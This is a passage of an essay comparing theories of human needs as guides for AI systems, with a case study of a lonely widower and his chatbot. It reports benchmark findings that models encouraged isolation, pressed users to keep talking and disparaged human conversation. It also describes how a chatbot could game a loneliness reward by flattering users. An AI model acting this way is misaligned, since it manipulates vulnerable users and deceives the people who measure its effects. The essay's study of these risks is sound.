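None of the 28 models reached the target of 90 out of 100, which Hilliard and colleagues admit is somewhat arbitrary. OpenAI's o3 scored highest, with 72 overall. It scored 87 for character, 79 for relationships, 68 for happiness, 66 for meaning, 83 for health, 88 for finances and 43 for faith. The overall score is a geometric mean (the seventh root of the product of the seven scores), which one low score lowers more than it would an ordinary average. Without the faith score, o3's overall score would have been 78.

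The first six dimensions come from the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele, who treated religious community as a pathway to flourishing rather than a component of it. Hilliard and colleagues added faith partly because the Barna Group, which researches faith and culture, found that people in active church communities tend to flourish more. That finding is consistent with VanderWeele's view, so it does not justify a separate dimension.

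*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) avoids relying on one group's list. It combines 809 measures from 26 benchmarks, invites experts to submit more, and says that no definitive classification is possible. A language model plays a teenage or adult user for up to six turns and tries to provoke a failure. Another model judges the conversation.

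In 48,540 conversations, ten models showed the helpful behaviour being tested 68.7 per cent of the time but avoided the harmful behaviour only 53.1 per cent of the time. They did worst on learning, avoiding harmful behaviour in 16.3 per cent of conversations. In one, a student under deadline pressure asked for a thesis and outline, and Claude Sonnet 5 eventually wrote the whole essay. This may have satisfied the student's preference, but it did nothing for their education. Because the simulated users were trying to make the models fail, these percentages do not show how often such failures happen in ordinary use. Neither benchmark measures what happens to real people afterwards.

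### Capabilities and company principles

In *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics*, Ratti and Graves (2025) propose another way to judge AI systems, which is to ask whether they expand or restrict Nussbaum's central capabilities. They focus on *conversion factors*, capability theorists' term for conditions, such as ramps on buses, that affect what people can do with what they have. For example, an app that detects early signs of disease does little for the health of someone who cannot reach a doctor.

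Alex John London and Hoda Heidari also draw on Sen and Nussbaum in *Beneficent Intelligence*. They hold that a system truly benefits people when it helps them advance their own life plans and well-being while respecting their rights. They distinguish this from unjustified paternalism, coercion, deception, exploitation and domination. Their account is useful for AI agents because an agent can do what someone asks while still exploiting them.

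AI companies have published principles for their models too. *Positive Alignment* (2026), by Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, some of whom work at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, describes two examples. OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how its models should handle conflicting instructions, and a 2025 update includes instructions to love humanity and be curious and warm. Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude, published in January 2026, combines helpfulness with ethics and safety. Under it, Claude should consider users' long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests. Laukkonen and colleagues think such documents still have to specify which dimensions of well-being a model should support and how to balance rival ideas of a good life.

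Anthropic and OpenAI have both consulted the public. About a thousand people helped to draft principles for an experimental Anthropic model, which was less biased than before and no less capable. OpenAI surveyed more than a thousand people and changed parts of its Model Spec, though it rejected some of their proposals as too risky. Consultation can show which principles people will accept, but those people may all overlook the same need.

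### Six tests for a list

A list that guides an AI system should pass six tests:

1. There is evidence that people in every culture come to harm without each item.
2. There is a moral reason to help people get what is on the list.
3. The list is complete enough that a system following it will not sacrifice something important.
4. It gives guidance when two items conflict.
5. It leaves people room to refuse.
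6. A system can observe whether people have each item, using signs that are hard to fake.

A complete list matters more for an AI system than for a government adviser. An adviser who notices that the list omits play can use common sense and consider it anyway, but a system trained to score well on the list may sacrifice people's play whenever this raises the score.

The sixth test is hard to pass because people can be content without things they need. A system may also learn to produce signs that a need has been met without meeting it. If developers reward a chatbot when users say they feel less lonely, it may learn to flatter them or to wait until they are in a good mood before asking. Illness and missed rent payments are harder to fake, but a system can detect them only if people let it see their medical and bank records.

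| Test | Maslow | Kenrick and colleagues | Max-Neef and colleagues | Doyal and Gough | Nussbaum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal | Partly: plausible for food, safety and love, but not self-actualization | Partly: many cultures share the motives, but people may not require what they want | Weak: relies largely on common sense | Good for health and basic agency, weaker for critical autonomy | Mixed: good for health, weak for concern for other species |
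| Moral reason | Only where frustrating a need causes harm | None: helping genes spread may not help the person | Partial: says unmet needs cause "pathologies", with little evidence | Good: avoiding serious harm, though the argument from duties leaves out babies | Good for those who share her idea of dignity |
| Complete | No: misses things people need but do not crave, such as iodine | No: omits mastery and meaning | Yes, but almost anything fits | Mostly: play and sex count only as means | Mostly: includes play, pleasure and attachment |
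| Conflicts | A clear order, but of urges and not importance | Little: orders motives mainly by when they develop | Little: only subsistence comes first | Some: shows who falls furthest short, but cannot rank health against autonomy | Little: sets ten minimums without ranking them |
| Refusal | Not addressed | Not addressed | Good for communities, less clear for individuals | Fair: values autonomy, but underplays the difference between fasting and starving | Strong: adults decide whether to use a capability |
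| Observable | Poor: holds that needs are mostly unconscious | Poor: surveys measure wanting, not having | Poor: no minimums, and relies on felt deprivation | Best: illness and disability are fairly easy to check | Poor: unused options are hard to see |

None of the five theories gives enough guidance on conflicts between needs. Maslow's order looks the most useful, but a designer who followed it might have an agent protect an old man from every fall before letting him visit his grandchildren. Doyal and Gough's list is the easiest to check, and Nussbaum's gives people the most room to refuse what they are offered. Combining the two lists would help with both checking needs and respecting refusals, but a system would still have to find out what people *could* do, which their past behaviour may not reveal.

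### The contented man and his chatbot

A sixty-year-old widower whose friends have moved away might stop feeling lonely once he starts talking to a chatbot every evening. He might also sleep well, go to work, and say he is content. If only his present preferences count, the chatbot is doing him good, since he chooses it every night.

Maslow's theory gives reasons both for and against thinking the man is worse off. He no longer longs for company, so his need for love does not motivate him. But Maslow also thought that people need to give affection and have a place in a group, and that going without makes them sick. On Kenrick and colleagues' account, people probably evolved to want friends because friends helped them survive. A chatbot may satisfy this desire without providing the help, as a sweetener satisfies a taste for sugar without providing energy. This possibility is a reason to check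 what else he has lost, but it does not show that he is worse off.

In Max-Neef's terms, the chatbot might be a genuine satisfier of affection or a pseudo-satisfier. It might also be an inhibiting satisfier, if it meets that need at the expense of participation. We would have to know how it affects him to decide which it is. Max-Neef would normally have a group discuss such a question, but this man has no group to discuss it with.

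Doyal and Gough include close relationships on their list of needs because these support people's autonomy. A man who has no close relationships but talks to a chatbot may seem healthy and able to run his life. However, if he has a stroke on a Friday night, nobody may notice until he misses work on Monday. If a need is something whose absence makes serious harm more likely, he may have an unmet need even though he feels well. Studies of isolated people would support this conclusion only in part, because most of the people studied did not have a chatbot to talk to.

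Nussbaum's list covers whether he could spend an evening with people if he wanted to. If he regularly turns down invitations, he has that capability and chooses not to use it, like someone who fasts. If he has nobody to ring, or has lost the confidence to do it, he lacks the capability even if he doesn't miss it. Ratti and Graves add that technology can change how people understand a capability, as social media has done with friendship. Once he counts the chatbot as a friend, asking him whether he has friends is no longer a reliable test of whether he has the capability.

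These lists support some modest rules for the chatbot, but they do not justify cutting the user off. The chatbot should not pretend to be human, press the user to stay or belittle other people. It could ask whether the user would like help finding company, and drop the subject if the answer is no.

Archiwaranguprok and colleagues found that the models in ImpactBench often broke rules like these. The models avoided inviting further conversation only 1.7 per cent of the time, and avoided encouraging isolation 23.3 per cent of the time. In one test, a simulated user felt that their sister did not listen. After some pressing, Gemini 3.7 Flash called itself a "much cleaner, more responsive outlet than a flawed human conversation".

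A chatbot could follow all these rules and still leave the man worse off in five years than he would have been without it. To test for this, researchers would have to follow lonely people for a long time and compare those who use chatbots with similar people who do not. Laukkonen and colleagues call for long-term studies of whether AI systems help people grow or make them dependent.

### The case against a fixed list

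Laukkonen and colleagues want AI to support human flourishing, but they oppose treating any account of it as final. Philosophers and cultures have never agreed on what a good life is. What helps a child may not help an adult, and knowledge about well-being keeps changing. They argue that a framework that treats the good as settled will "quickly become oppressive". The danger is greater when a few companies serve billions of people, because one company's mistake can spread everywhere. They would rather let users and communities adapt AI systems to their own values, under the oversight of many institutions.

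A list of needs can stay the same while the things that satisfy them vary with age and culture. Doyal and Gough also expect new evidence to change their list of intermediate needs.

Laukkonen and colleagues use lists themselves. They suggest that organisations could adopt values that recur in many cultures, including safety, relationships, agency, making sense of one's life and taking part in a moral community. They also propose using changes in people's sense of autonomy, competence and relatedness as early signs of long-term flourishing. Their proposals come close to a short list of needs, though they hold it more tentatively than most need theorists do.

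Laukkonen and colleagues admit that some cultures reject even these values, and that no approach to alignment is neutral. Letting each community decide raises Nussbaum's worry about majority votes, since a community might adapt its chatbot to discourage girls from studying science. Laukkonen and colleagues would protect liberty and pluralism in such a case, so, like Nussbaum, they would limit what communities may decide.

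Defenders of preferences raise a different objection, which is that a person can correct a system that misjudges what he wants, but a system that relies on a list of needs may treat his disagreement as another symptom. They can add that a company could use a list as an excuse to steer him towards whatever it sells, as Meituan might with its framework. But relying on preferences does not protect him from this either, because a company can profit from his preference for flattery.

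As a compromise, a system could use a list of needs to choose what to notice and ask about, then act on the user's answer. If the widower had told his chatbot in January that he wanted to see people every week, he could hardly call a reminder in March paternalistic. Laukkonen and colleagues call this kind of help "consented guidance". Many defenders of preferences could accept it, since they think informed preferences matter most.

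The compromise works less well for children, who may refuse things they badly need, and for decisions that designers make before there is a user to ask. It also leaves a disagreement about the widower. If he knows all the risks and still wants to spend every evening with the chatbot, both sides would let him. But a defender of preferences would say the company had served him well, while Doyal and Gough would ask who will look after him when he is ill.
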